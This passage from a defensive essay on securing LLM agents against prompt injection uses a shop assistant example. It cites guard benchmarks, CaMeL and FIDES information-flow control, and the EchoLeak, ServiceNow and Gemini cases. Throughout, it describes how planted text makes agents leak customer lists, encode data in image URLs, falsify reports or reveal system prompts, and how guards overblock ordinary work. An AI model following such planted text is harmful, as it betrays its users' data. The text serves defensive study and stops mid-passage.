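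For each proposed call, the guard identifies the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the source that prompted it, then checks whether the task's rights cover the action. For sensitive actions it also estimates the risk, which can make the decision stricter but cannot permit anything outside those rights. The guard also tracks earlier steps and reacts to suspicious sequences, such as reading a secret and then sending data out. In the shop, such a rule could catch the planted ticket that sends the customer list to a stranger.

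Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on 150 tasks from software, file management, finance, law and telecommunications. Of these, 100 contained attacks and 50 were ordinary. In one version of the test, they put the policy into the prompt and asked the model to apply it. In the other, the guard enforced it.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% |
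| Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% |
| Policy enforced by the guard | 4% | 75% |

The first two rows differ by only five attacks out of 100, which could easily be chance. The difference between 17 and 4 is much harder to explain by chance, but it does not measure the effect of enforcement alone, because the guard also contributed its risk estimates and its record of earlier steps. Unlike the shop's refund function, AIRGuard does not authorize actions by fixed rules alone, because its risk estimates can involve a language model.

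*NetInjectBench* (2026), a test in which agents manage computer networks, found the same order with a simpler check. Agents took unsafe actions in 82.5% of attack scenarios without a defence, in 25.6% with safety instructions in the prompt, and in none when code checked each action against trusted records. The last result depends on attackers being unable to alter the records. The instructions helped far more here than in Qin and colleagues' test. In Aljumaily and colleagues' test, a warning in the prompt had no measurable effect on one model and cut attacks by about a third on the other. The benefit of a rule in the prompt therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

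Enforcement reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed. Qin and colleagues found a drop of 12 to 18 points on each of three additional models, so the 11-point drop over 50 tasks, which might be due to chance if taken alone, fits a pattern. An automated judge found that the guard had clearly overreacted in 6% of the ordinary tasks with GPT-5.4 mini and in 18% with two of the other models. With two competing guards, GPT-5.4 mini completed fewer of the same tasks (60% and 52%).

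In one attack case, the guard stopped the attack but also prevented the agent from completing the user's task. The user wanted a presentation updated, and a helper script included with the agent's instructions would have added a hidden note to the slides. The task's rights covered reading and writing files but not running programs, so the guard blocked the script, and the agent told the user that it could not complete the task. The utility figures exclude such cases because they count only tasks without an attack.

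The advantage was also smaller on a second benchmark, AgentTrap, which hides attacks in add-on instructions and scripts. With GPT-5.4 mini, the guard reduced successful attacks from 12 of 91 to 8. The two competing guards let through 17 and 20, more than with no defence, which suggests that differences between runs or set-ups are at least as large as the guard's effect. The results were clearer for models that were more vulnerable without a guard. With GPT-5.3-Codex, attack success fell from 63.7% to 9.9%. In most of the attacks that still succeeded against the two GPT models, the guard had not classified the decisive action as risky.

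### Why each control needs the other

No design in these experiments used validation to block bad values without also using authorization. The closest is the single agent with JSON summaries, whose 14.18% result shows that format matters even without a check. A required format disrupts many attacks, but even a stricter one would leave the agent's rights unchanged, and a valid email address can still belong to the attacker.

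Authorization without argument checks produced the most contradictory results, 0.31% for the split email assistant and 67% for the list of allowed tools. Both controls limit which tools a component may call. In the email experiment, the component that read the attacker's text had no dangerous tool, and the task didn't require one. In the other experiment, one agent both read the attacker's text and held the tools its task required. A list of tools therefore protects well if the shop can assign reading and acting to separate components, but poorly if one agent has to do both.

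If one agent does both, most of the protection has to come from checking the arguments. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested this on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The system ties each sensitive argument to a source, so that a payment's recipient must be one the user named or come from a particular field of a particular file. With the full system, 5.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 45.4% without a defence. Removing only the ties between arguments and sources raised the rate to 24.0% and hardly changed the share of tasks completed.

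Li and colleagues also removed the component that grants extra permissions during a task. Security stayed the same, at 4.8%, but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack instead of 44.3%, fewer than with no defence, because rules fixed at the start blocked steps that the tasks turned out to need. In this system, restricting arguments provided most of the security, and extending permissions preserved much of the usefulness.

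In a smaller test, the researchers added restrictions one at a time and replayed 285 unauthorized calls. A permission that named only the tool admitted 89% of them. Also requiring arguments from the right source reduced this to 81%, requiring the right stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to 2%. The size of each drop is weak evidence about real attacks, because the researchers added many of the wrong-stage and repeated calls themselves. The test does show that a correct recipient is not enough to make a call authorized. Like the limit on uses, the shop's refund function guards against repeated calls, by subtracting earlier refunds from the price paid before it allows another.

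Validation, in turn, makes authorization reliable. The naive and hardened monitors of Aljumaily and colleagues both restrict arguments, but the naive one allowed 18 of the 33 harmful variants and the hardened one allowed 6. A rule that the agent may write only to the reports folder fails if the code misreads a path that leads elsewhere, and a rule about recipients fails if the code checks only the first address in a list. A correct authorization rule can then still approve the wrong action, as could happen if the shop's software parsed a refund twice.

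The experiments therefore don't support adding up separate percentages for validation and authorization. For an agent that reads untrusted text and can also act, the low rates came from designs in which code could determine the exact values in a call and whether the task allowed them.

### Small and older models

Aljumaily and colleagues used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from a family released in 2024, and GPT-5 mini dates from 2025. The results for Opus 5 suggest that current large models follow planted instructions much less often, so the undefended rates of 66% and 86% are not reliable estimates for a modern assistant. Larger models are not always more resistant, since the 7B model proposed the attacker's call more often than the 1.5B model.

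The results for the monitors carry over better to other models, because code that refuses a call does so whichever model proposes it. If a newer model proposed the attacker's call in only 1% of episodes, a monitor that stops nine such calls in ten would reduce successful attacks from 1% to 0.1%. An experiment with 156 episodes could not detect that difference. Weak models and attacks selected for past success are therefore useful for testing a monitor, because they produce enough of the attacker's calls to measure how many it stops.

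A stronger model may still expose weaknesses that a small one does not. The Qwen models copied the attacker's values unchanged. A more capable model under an attacker's influence might try other forms of a refused value, or reach the same goal through another permitted tool. The difference between 18 and 6 admitted variants could therefore matter more in practice than in these runs.

The effect on ordinary tasks generalises least well. The strictest monitor helped the 1.5B model by blocking the model's own mistakes and made no difference to the 7B model, while AIRGuard made all four newer models less useful on its domain tasks. The guards and tasks also differed, so the choice of model is only one possible explanation. To find out how its own rules affect ordinary work, a shop would have to test them on its own tickets with the model it intends to use.

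## Which leaks and manipulations pass both checks?

Suppose Ben's assistant uses both authorization and input validation. A customer named Dora opens a ticket about a late parcel, and further down she tells the assistant to email her the customer list. Ben asks for a summary of the day's tickets. The model reads Dora's text and proposes two calls, and both run.

| Check | `read_customer_list` | `send_email` |
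|---|---|---|
| Validation | No arguments to test | One address in the correct form, a text of permitted length |
| Authorization | Support staff may read the list | Support staff may email customers, and Dora is a customer |

The code worked correctly in all four cells. Support staff need the list to find customers who have lost their order number, and they email customers all day. A length limit reduces the damage somewhat. At 60 characters per customer, a 5,000-character email can list about 80 customers, but the model can send several emails.

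If *M* is the set of calls that Ben may make and *W* the set of calls he wants, the code tests whether a call *c* satisfies

*c* ∈ *M*,

while Ben would want it to test

*c* ∈ *M* ∩ *W*.

The login and the shop's rules determine *M*. The application can infer *W* only from Ben's request for a summary. Progent approximates *W* by having a model turn that request into rules, and it would probably stop Dora, because a summary requires no email. If Ben had asked the assistant to answer the day's tickets, the rules would have had to allow an email to Dora.

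This makes the assistant a confused deputy. The usual remedy, checking the requester's rights, does not help because the session is Ben's and the code treats him as the requester. Surapani and colleagues recommend that developers keep two separate maps, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where content came from and where it can go. The ticket system is on both maps because it needs protection and also supplies text written by strangers, but the shop's checks use only the map of authority.

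### The same flaw in three products

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed a flaw in how Google's assistant Gemini worked with Google Calendar. According to The Hacker News, an outsider sent the victim an invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim later asked Gemini about the day's appointments, the assistant read the calendar, created a new event and wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings into it. The outsider could open that event in many company calendars.

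Gemini's user was allowed to read the calendar and add events. The mistake was treating a new event in the user's own calendar as private when other people could read it. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes Miggo calling the planted text "syntactically innocuous", because a user might plausibly have typed the same request. Google confirmed and fixed the flaw.

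The ServiceNow case is closer to the shop's. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist agents can pass tasks to one another. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and put instructions into a ticket as that user. When an administrator had an agent categorize the ticket, the agent brought in a second one that could read and change records. Together they copied the text of a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, though the user was not allowed to see that text.

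ServiceNow's access rules stopped that user from opening the confidential ticket directly. But the agents ran with the rights of the person who started them. In this case that was the administrator, who could read one ticket and edit the other. Running agents with the user's own rights gives little protection when the user is an administrator. In other tests, Costello got the agents to email data out and to make an attacker an administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

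ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were working as designed. It clarified its documentation and, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, emailed customers about the risk, but it left the feature on by default. Costello partly agrees with ServiceNow's diagnosis. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and follows from the default settings, but he would have preferred customers to switch the feature on themselves.

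AdExchanger contrasts this with another flaw that Costello's team reported, which let an attacker who knew only a ServiceNow user's email address impersonate that user. ServiceNow fixed that flaw quickly. Impersonation breaks a rule that the software was supposed to enforce, whereas in the recruited-agents case the software enforced all its rules and the data still reached someone who had no right to it. Other companies judge by the outcome. Microsoft (2025) counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability if it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. The copied ticket would meet that standard.

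EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, found and named it. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, traces the path of the data. An outsider sent an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search retrieved the email together with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically requested the image, which sent the data to the outsider's server.

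Three of Microsoft's protections failed along the way:

- A detector for planted instructions let the email through because it read like a request to the human recipient.
- A filter that removed outside links from answers missed some of the notations in which a link can be written.
- The browser could load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any other address on request.

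EchoLeak succeeded partly because of validation errors in the filter and the list of sites, but these affected only the last part of the path. Copilot was entitled to read both the email and the documents on the employee's behalf, and no permission rule prevented the email from directing how Copilot used the documents. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" and compares it to an unprivileged program that gets a privileged one to open files for it, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

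Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft said that customers did not need to do anything and that it knew of no exploitation. Ravia believes that no administrator's configuration would have prevented the attack, so the shop could not have relied on careful settings in the meantime. Ravia and Costello both worked for companies that sell protection against such attacks, but the vendors confirmed the behaviour in both cases.

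### Data that leaves through the answer

An enforcement point in front of an email tool would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot could not send email by itself. Displaying a model's answer can leak data, although applications often treat the answer as mere text. To show an image, a browser contacts the server named in the image's address, and that address can contain other text, such as a customer's name. A link works the same way once somebody clicks on it. Ben is allowed to read the answer, and checks on tool calls never run because no tool call takes place.

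EchoLeak attracted attention because it needed no click, but its method was already well known. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Copilot was one of them. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found in February 2024 that an email could make Copilot collect data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link, and Microsoft fixed this in July.

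Unlike most of the problems in this section, this one has a conventional solution: another enforcement point between the model's answer and the screen. The shop can remove all images from answers and allow links only to web addresses on a list. Amazon went further with its assistant Amazon Q for Business and stopped making links clickable. The shop's customers would lose the link to the courier's tracking page, but code can add it using the validated order number, so the model never writes a web address.

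The rule must cover every notation the browser understands, and the list must contain only sites that won't forward requests. EchoLeak exploited failures to meet both requirements, and new failures still turn up. In 2026, Willison reported in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that Ayush Paul had found a hole in the tool Anthropic's Claude uses to fetch web pages. Until then, the tool's protection against such leaks had impressed Willison.

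Some signals leave without any text. Microsoft points out that if an outsider can observe whether the assistant calls a certain tool, the call itself can convey one bit, a yes or a no. An eight-digit order number contains

log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 26.6 bits,

so 27 such signals would reveal it. That is slow for a customer list but fast enough for a password. Authorization permits every one of these calls, and validation finds nothing wrong with their arguments. Narisetty and colleagues report that the developers of CaMeL, a defence that tracks where the values in tool calls come from, demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system. One of them used an error that an attacker could trigger. The shop can make such signals rarer by giving outsiders fewer effects to observe, for instance by sending all replies at fixed times, but it is hard to find every one.

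### False reports and misleading summaries

An attacker may want to falsify a report rather than steal data. In the comparison of monitors by Aljumaily and colleagues, every attack that got past the strictest monitor put a false pressure reading into a report that the agent was supposed to write. The shop's assistant also writes a report each Friday, about the courier, with the number of lost parcels and a paragraph of comments. Ben's manager uses it to decide whether to renew the courier's contract.

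Authorization must allow the model to write the report, because that is its task. Validation can require the number of lost parcels to be a whole number no greater than the number sent. If 30 parcels disappeared and a planted text gets the model to write 3, the report passes both checks. The shop can avoid this by having ordinary code count the lost parcels in the order database and insert the figure, but no such calculation exists for the comments.

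A summary can also mislead by omission. Suppose twelve tickets report an overheating charger, and a thirteenth, written by someone connected with the manufacturer, causes the model to describe the other twelve as ordinary delivery questions. Code could require the summary to cite all thirteen ticket numbers, which would expose a missing ticket but not a wrong description. If each sentence links to its ticket, Ben can check it, but he asked for a summary to avoid reading the tickets.

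The text may also contain an instruction for Ben. If the assistant tells him that the courier has a new bank account and he changes the payment details himself, the change passes the authorization check because he is allowed to make it. Validation can confirm that the account number has the right form, but not that it belongs to the courier. The shop can guard against this with an old accounting practice, telephoning the courier on a number it already has.

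Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such harms from its goals, and they expect the problem to grow as people act on more text that agents write. It is hard to tell how large the problem is now, because most benchmarks in this field count only forbidden actions. A system with an attack success rate of zero on such a benchmark may still produce a false summary every time.

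Detectors and better models can make false summaries less likely, but the shop can set firm limits only on their consequences. The refund function already does this by taking the order's status from the courier's record instead of a summary.

### What the model already has

Authorization controls which data may reach the model, so it can't protect data the model always receives, such as the operator's instructions. The shop's system message might tell the assistant to offer a 20% discount to customers who threaten to leave. Ana has no permission to read that message, but the model receives it along with her question and can repeat or describe it to her.

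The shop could search each answer for sentences from the system message, but this would catch a literal copy and miss a paraphrase, a translation or an encoded version. Closing the chat window to free text would not be enough either. The Hacker News reports that researchers at the security company Praetorian got an assistant that performed only certain functions to encode its instructions and write them into form fields. Praetorian concludes that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to may be used to leak data.

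The dependable control is to put nothing secret in the system message. Passwords and access keys belong in the code that runs the tools, where the model never receives them. Code should also enforce any limit on the discount, so that a customer who learns the rule can't claim more than the shop was willing to give. A leaked system message could still embarrass the shop, and a competitor might be interested in how the instructions were phrased. Some companies will care about this, and they can rely only on detectors and the model's training.

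Data the model memorised in training is even harder to control. When an assistant repeats a customer's address from a document in its training data, no search took place, so no enforcement point could check whether the reader was allowed to see the document. A validator can recognise a postal address in the answer, but it cannot block every address, because the assistant needs Ana's own to confirm a delivery. The application could compare each address in the answer with the records Ana may read and block the rest. This works for addresses and order numbers, but not for a sentence about somebody's illness, which has no fixed form and appears in no table.

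The effective controls are those the shop puts in place before the model is in use. It can leave personal data out of the training set, or follow Bhatt and colleagues' rule that only people entitled to see every training document may use the model. It can do neither for the documents a supplier used to train the original model, and can only ask what the supplier removed.

### Conclusions from permitted records

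A person can also learn something confidential without receiving any confidential record. Suppose the shop keeps salaries secret but lets employees ask the assistant for average monthly pay in any group of at least four people. Ben asks about the support team, five people with an average of 3,000 euros. Then he asks about the same team without Carla, and the average is 2,900. Carla therefore earns

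5 × 3,000 − 4 × 2,900 = 3,400 euros.

Both questions were well formed, both groups were large enough, and Ben had the right to both answers. A higher minimum would not help, because the subtraction works for two groups of any size that differ by one person. For statistics there are known remedies. The software can refuse a question whose group overlaps too much with an earlier one, or add a little random noise to each average, as differential privacy does. With noise of 50 euros in either direction on each average, Ben's estimate could be off by as much as

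5 × 50 + 4 × 50 = 450 euros,

though he could narrow it down by repeating the questions if the software drew new noise each time.

Text has no comparable remedy. Ben is allowed to read every support ticket. In one, a customer asks for deliveries after six because she lives alone and works late. In another, she asks the shop to hold a parcel while she is in hospital, and in a third she gives her new address. Each ticket is routine on its own, but if Ben asks the assistant what it can find out about her, he may learn that her home is empty this week. He could always have pieced this together by hand, but it would have taken him an afternoon, and the rule that lets support staff read all tickets was made when nobody read them all.

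Nobody could write a rule for every sensitive combination. Twenty kinds of record form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and whether a group is sensitive depends on what the records contain. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation as one of the two main gaps in existing work on agent authorization. The shop can still cap how many customers or tickets a request may touch, and log requests so that someone can notice an unusual one. A cap works against bulk collection, but it would not protect the customer in hospital, because three tickets were enough to reveal the sensitive information.

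### Would tighter permissions be enough?

In his note on EchoLeak, Willison gives the name "lethal trifecta" to three conditions for such thefts: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Dora cannot get the list if the shop completely removes any one of them. It is therefore partly correct that she succeeded only because Ben has too many rights, but his work involves all three conditions.

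| Change | What it would prevent | What it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Ben loses the customer list | Theft of the list | Finding customers who have lost their order number, warning buyers about a dangerous product |
| Ben may no longer email customers | Theft by email | Answering tickets |
| The assistant may no longer read tickets | Instructions planted in tickets | Summaries and drafts, the reason the shop bought it |
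| For each ticket, the assistant may use only its author's records and write only to that author | Theft of other customers' data through a reply | Comparing complaints, writing to everyone whose parcel was on the same van |

The first two changes protect less than they seem to. Even without the list, Dora could ask for other customers' tickets, which also contain names and addresses. The ServiceNow agents, for example, copied a ticket. Even without email, the data could leave through a calendar entry, a field in Dora's own ticket or an image in an answer. To remove a condition completely, the shop has to find every alternative like these.

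Excluding outsiders' text is more thorough. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft reportedly gave customers options to keep external messages out of Copilot in some contexts, although Copilot may then miss something relevant. An office that uses its assistant mainly for internal documents might accept this, but a support department cannot, because nearly everything it reads comes from outside.

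The shop can also restrict the assistant's rights without changing Ben's. Microsoft lets companies label sensitive files so that Copilot will not summarize them, even for people who are allowed to open them. If the customer list had such a label, Ben could still look up a name in the shop's own software. He would lose only the assistant's help with the list, which may be acceptable for something he does twice a week. AppOmni similarly recommends that ServiceNow's customers put agents into separate teams, so that one that reads tickets cannot call on one that changes records. AppOmni expects this to limit the damage to whatever the agents in one team can do.

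The option in the last row of the table is the best of the four for a shop. Whatever Dora writes in her ticket, a reply to it can contain only her own data. This option requires a new session for each ticket, so that text from Dora's ticket is not still in the prompt when the assistant handles Ana's. Most support work would continue as before, and the shop could write narrower tools for the exceptions. If the shop needs to warn buyers of the charger, for example, the model might choose only the product number, while code finds the buyers and sends them a message Ben wrote. Planted instructions could at worst cause a warning about the wrong product.

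So the objection is right about many tasks, but it fails where text from outside has to determine what the assistant does. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. They regard such tasks as the deepest open problem for defences that control actions, since nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

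The shop's courier may write that Tuesday's deliveries have moved to Thursday and that customers can choose another day on a web page. Ben asks the assistant to tell the affected customers. To do so, the assistant needs the right to read the courier's message, look up the customers and send them the page's address. A forged message with a different address would lead to the same sequence of calls, with arguments in the same form and under the same rights. If the shop withdrew these rights, it would stop both the forgery and the courier's real announcement.

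## Can tracking where data came from, or asking a person, close the gap?

The courier's announcement and the forgery have different authors, even though both would lead to the same calls. If the software records each value's source, or provenance, it can check whether that source has the right to cause this action.

The general method is called information-flow control, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites research on it from 1976. Software labels data and keeps the labels attached as the data moves through a program. An integrity label records who may have written a piece of data, and therefore whether it may direct actions. A confidentiality label records who may receive it. In the simplest version, the integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is either public or secret.

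### Labels on Dora's ticket

A reply to a customer combines several pieces of data, so it needs a label of its own. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a study from Microsoft, give the usual rules. If *W*(*x*) is the set of people who may have written *x* and *R*(*x*) the set who may read it, a text *z* made from *x* and *y* has

*W*(*z*) = *W*(*x*) ∪ *W*(*y*) and *R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

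When a result draws on two sources, anyone who could write to either source could have influenced the result, and only people who may read both sources may read it. Sibo Liu's memory system applies the same reading rule to its summaries.

Suppose Ben asks the assistant to answer Dora's ticket, and the model obeys her text and puts the customer list into the reply.

| Value | Who may have written it | Who may read it |
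|---|---|---|
| Ben's request | Ben | Anyone |
| Dora's ticket, with her address | Dora | Dora, support staff |
| Customer list | The shop, its customers | Support staff |
| Reply containing the list | Ben, Dora, the shop, its customers | Support staff |

The recipient's address comes from the ticket. A rule against emailing addresses from untrusted sources would stop Dora, but it would also stop every honest reply, because customers always supply their own addresses. The list's confidentiality label gives a better reason to refuse. An email may go out only if

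recipients ⊆ *R*(content),

and Dora does not belong to the support staff. This check doesn't depend on recognising an instruction in the ticket. It would also stop the email if Ben had pasted the list into the reply by mistake.

The rule limits what Dora can steal, but the model may still follow her instructions to do things that disclose nothing, such as cancelling an order. Costa and colleagues therefore add an integrity rule, under which a consequential call may run only if trusted data alone led to it. This rule is very restrictive in an ordinary agent, because everything the model proposes after reading a ticket counts as untrusted. When Costa and colleagues applied such rules to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, it completed 38% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, down from 99%, and 20% of the Slack tasks, down from 93%.

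Confidentiality labels can also block harmless answers. If Dora asks how many other customers have reported an overheating charger, the answer "twelve" comes from tickets she isn't allowed to read, so its label blocks it. The shop would have to write an exception, called declassification, to release such counts. Each exception needs care, because Ben worked out Carla's salary from averages that also looked harmless.

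### A plan written before anyone opens the ticket

Dora's text would do less damage if it never reached the model that chooses the actions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models for this purpose. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers only by name, as in "display summary 1 to the user".

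Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in this design. Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to look up the address, and a sentence planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker even though every step follows the plan.

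DeepMind's own system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), adds labels to the two models. If Ben asks it to answer ticket 7731, it could proceed as follows.

1. The privileged model receives Ben's request and the tool descriptions, and nothing else. It writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.

```
ticket = read_ticket("7731")
number = ask_reader("Which order is this about?", ticket, eight_digits)
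order  = find_order(number)
reply  = ask_reader("Answer the ticket.", [ticket, order], text)
send_email(to=ticket.author, body=reply)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan line by line. It stores the ticket together with a label for its sources and a label for its permitted readers.
3. At each `ask_reader`, the interpreter passes the data to the quarantined model. The answer has to fit the form named in the plan, and it goes into a variable. The privileged model never receives it.
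4. The interpreter gives each new variable the combined labels of the values it came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool, a small function that receives the arguments with their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

Dora's text cannot add `read_customer_list` to this plan, because the privileged model finished the plan before the interpreter opened her ticket. The labels matter when the task needs confidential data. Suppose Dora has lost her order number, and the plan gives the quarantined model the customer list so that it can find her. Her ticket can make that model copy the whole list into the reply. The reply carries the list's label, so the policy blocks it.

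The policy would also refuse an honest reply, because everything derived from the list has the same label. The shop can avoid this by adding a tool that uses ordinary code to find Dora's record and returns only that record, with a label that lets Dora read it.

### What the labels prove, and what they miss

The refusal of honest replies also appears in a formal analysis. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of secrets that an attacker can tell apart from what the agent sends out. The agent is relatively secure if

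leaks(agent) ⊆ leaks(reference),

which means that planted text reveals no difference that the task itself could not reveal. A proof-checking program, Isabelle, verified the results. For a small agent with CaMeL-style labels, Dongol proved security whatever the quarantined model does. But the labels achieved this by blocking every message to the outsider, including the one the user wanted to send.

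A second result, which Dongol proves, is that a plan that branches on private data can leak it even though every message passes the label check. Suppose the shop keeps a private list of customers it suspects of fraud. A plan asks the quarantined model a question about Dora, then sends a friendly standard reply if the answer is "no" and a cool one if it is "yes". Both texts are public, so both pass the check. But if the quarantined model can read the private list, Dora's ticket can make its answer depend on whether she is on it, and she can tell from the tone of the reply.

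CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap by labelling values with the conditions that decided them as well as the data they came from. Dongol leaves this mode to future work. Costa and colleagues accept the same gap in their own system. They argue that closing it completely would block an agent that had read anything secret from calling nearly every tool with publicly visible effects.

CaMeL's security depends heavily on its policies. In reruns of CaMeL reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model with the policies off. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. CaMeL's developers list the need to write and maintain policies among its weaknesses. Willison's example policy allows an email to a recipient the user already trusts and requires the user to approve any other. At a support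 desk, that would mean an approval request for nearly every reply.

CaMeL also uses more computing. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which presents a competing system, measured CaMeL with GPT-4o mini on attacked AgentDojo tasks. CaMeL took in about 28,100 tokens per task, compared with 13,540 for an agent without a defence. It also produced more output, 1,500 tokens compared with 280, partly because the model has to write a program.

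### Letting in a yes or a no

Ben may also ask for something that depends on what the ticket contains, such as "If Dora's parcel is lost, open a claim with the courier." CaMeL can write both possibilities into its plan in advance. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, instead lets the planning model decide as it goes along, as an ordinary agent does.

When a tool returns trusted data, FIDES shows it to the planning model. If showing a result would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about its contents. The planning model can also restrict that answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list.

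FIDES also records the form of an answer in the answer's label. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so a planted sentence can turn "no" into "yes" but cannot name a tool or an email address. A policy may therefore let the planning model act on a yes or no from an untrusted ticket but block it from seeing free text. Dora can still lie about her parcel, so the shop still needs its refund checks.

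In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes in the last case, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after reading the logs. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
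|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Hiding untrusted data in variables thus recovered some of the task completions lost to the policies, except in the travel tasks, where the policies had rarely blocked anything. Many failures occurred because GPT-4o mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so the loss may be smaller with newer models.

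The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. A shop has to choose its labels without a list of future attacks, and can easily overlook a field, such as the name a customer registers under. The attacks were also fixed. Few AgentDojo tasks needed answers restricted to yes or no, so the tests left them out and provide no evidence about that part of the design.

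### When the text has to choose the action

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer would solve it whatever the data contains. Forwarding the three latest emails is such a task. In a data-dependent task, the agent has to learn something from the data before it can choose its next step. They classify 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as data dependent, compared with 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks.

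Restricted answers help with some of these tasks, but not with a request like "do what this email asks". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a privileged model cannot plan a task whose steps are written in the untrusted text, because it would have to read that text first.

In the reruns reported in *The LLMbda Calculus*, one task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that fetched the instructions and carried them out, with a branch for every tool. The program itself contained no untrusted text, but the file determined everything it did, so with the policies off, an attacker who could edit the file could use any tool. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports that four separately developed systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, have trouble with the same few AgentDojo cases, such as making a payment according to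 instructions in a document. It concludes that these cases show a limit of information-flow defences in general.

More precise rules about where data came from do not remove this limit. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) have a model decide, from the user's request alone, which tool each important argument must come from. A flight number, for example, must come from the flight search, so the software rejects one taken from a planted hotel listing. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, this reduced attack success from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of its tasks. But Wang and colleagues exclude requests to do what an email says, and attacks that poison the proper source. Dora's address passes their test because a ticket is the proper source for its writer's address.

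The shop can label the courier's announcement with the name of its writer. Costa and colleagues mention that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. If the server confirms that a message came from the courier's domain, a policy could let the message supply only new delivery dates and links to the courier's own website. The forged message would fail this test unless the attacker had broken into the courier's mail system. This approach suits a few known partners, but thousands of customers also write to the shop, which has no reason to let any of them direct its assistant.

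### Details without new authority

Most requests lie between a fully specified action and "do whatever it says". For example, Ben may ask the assistant to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The search result has to supply the file's name, but it should not be able to add a second recipient. SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, tries to enforce this difference. Text the agent reads may fill in the details of an action the user has authorized, but it can't authorize another one.

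SARA first has a model turn the user's request into a list of permitted effects, with the objects and people they may involve. A separate check called the Action Probe, which also uses a model, then receives each tool result and the list of tools, but not the user's request. It looks for text that urges an action, and records the tool and arguments involved. For example, it records the address in "forward the report to this address" as part of a proposed action, but treats the same address in an email's signature as ordinary data.

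The record does not condemn the text, since honest customers urge actions all the time. It means that SARA will fully review every later call with an outside effect. To pass, a call needs three kinds of support:

- goal support, meaning that the operation, its target and its scope are within the user's request
- chain support, meaning that the objects it depends on came from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded
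- argument support, meaning that each value comes from the user, from such an earlier call, or from a harmless default.

Another rule stops an attacker from making a value look legitimate by repeating it. Suppose an address first appears in planted text and later in a search result. SARA does not count the second appearance as support, because it still has the first on record.

If Ben asks for an answer to Dora's ticket, an email containing the customer list should fail for lack of goal support. Dora's address is a harder case. She has urged the assistant to write to it, so it is on record, and it passes only if SARA decides that "answer Dora's ticket" already covers writing to her. A person would see at once that it does, and a good model would probably get this right too.

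The developers compared SARA with CaMeL and several other defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent discovers along the way. The first three columns of figures show task completion without attacks.

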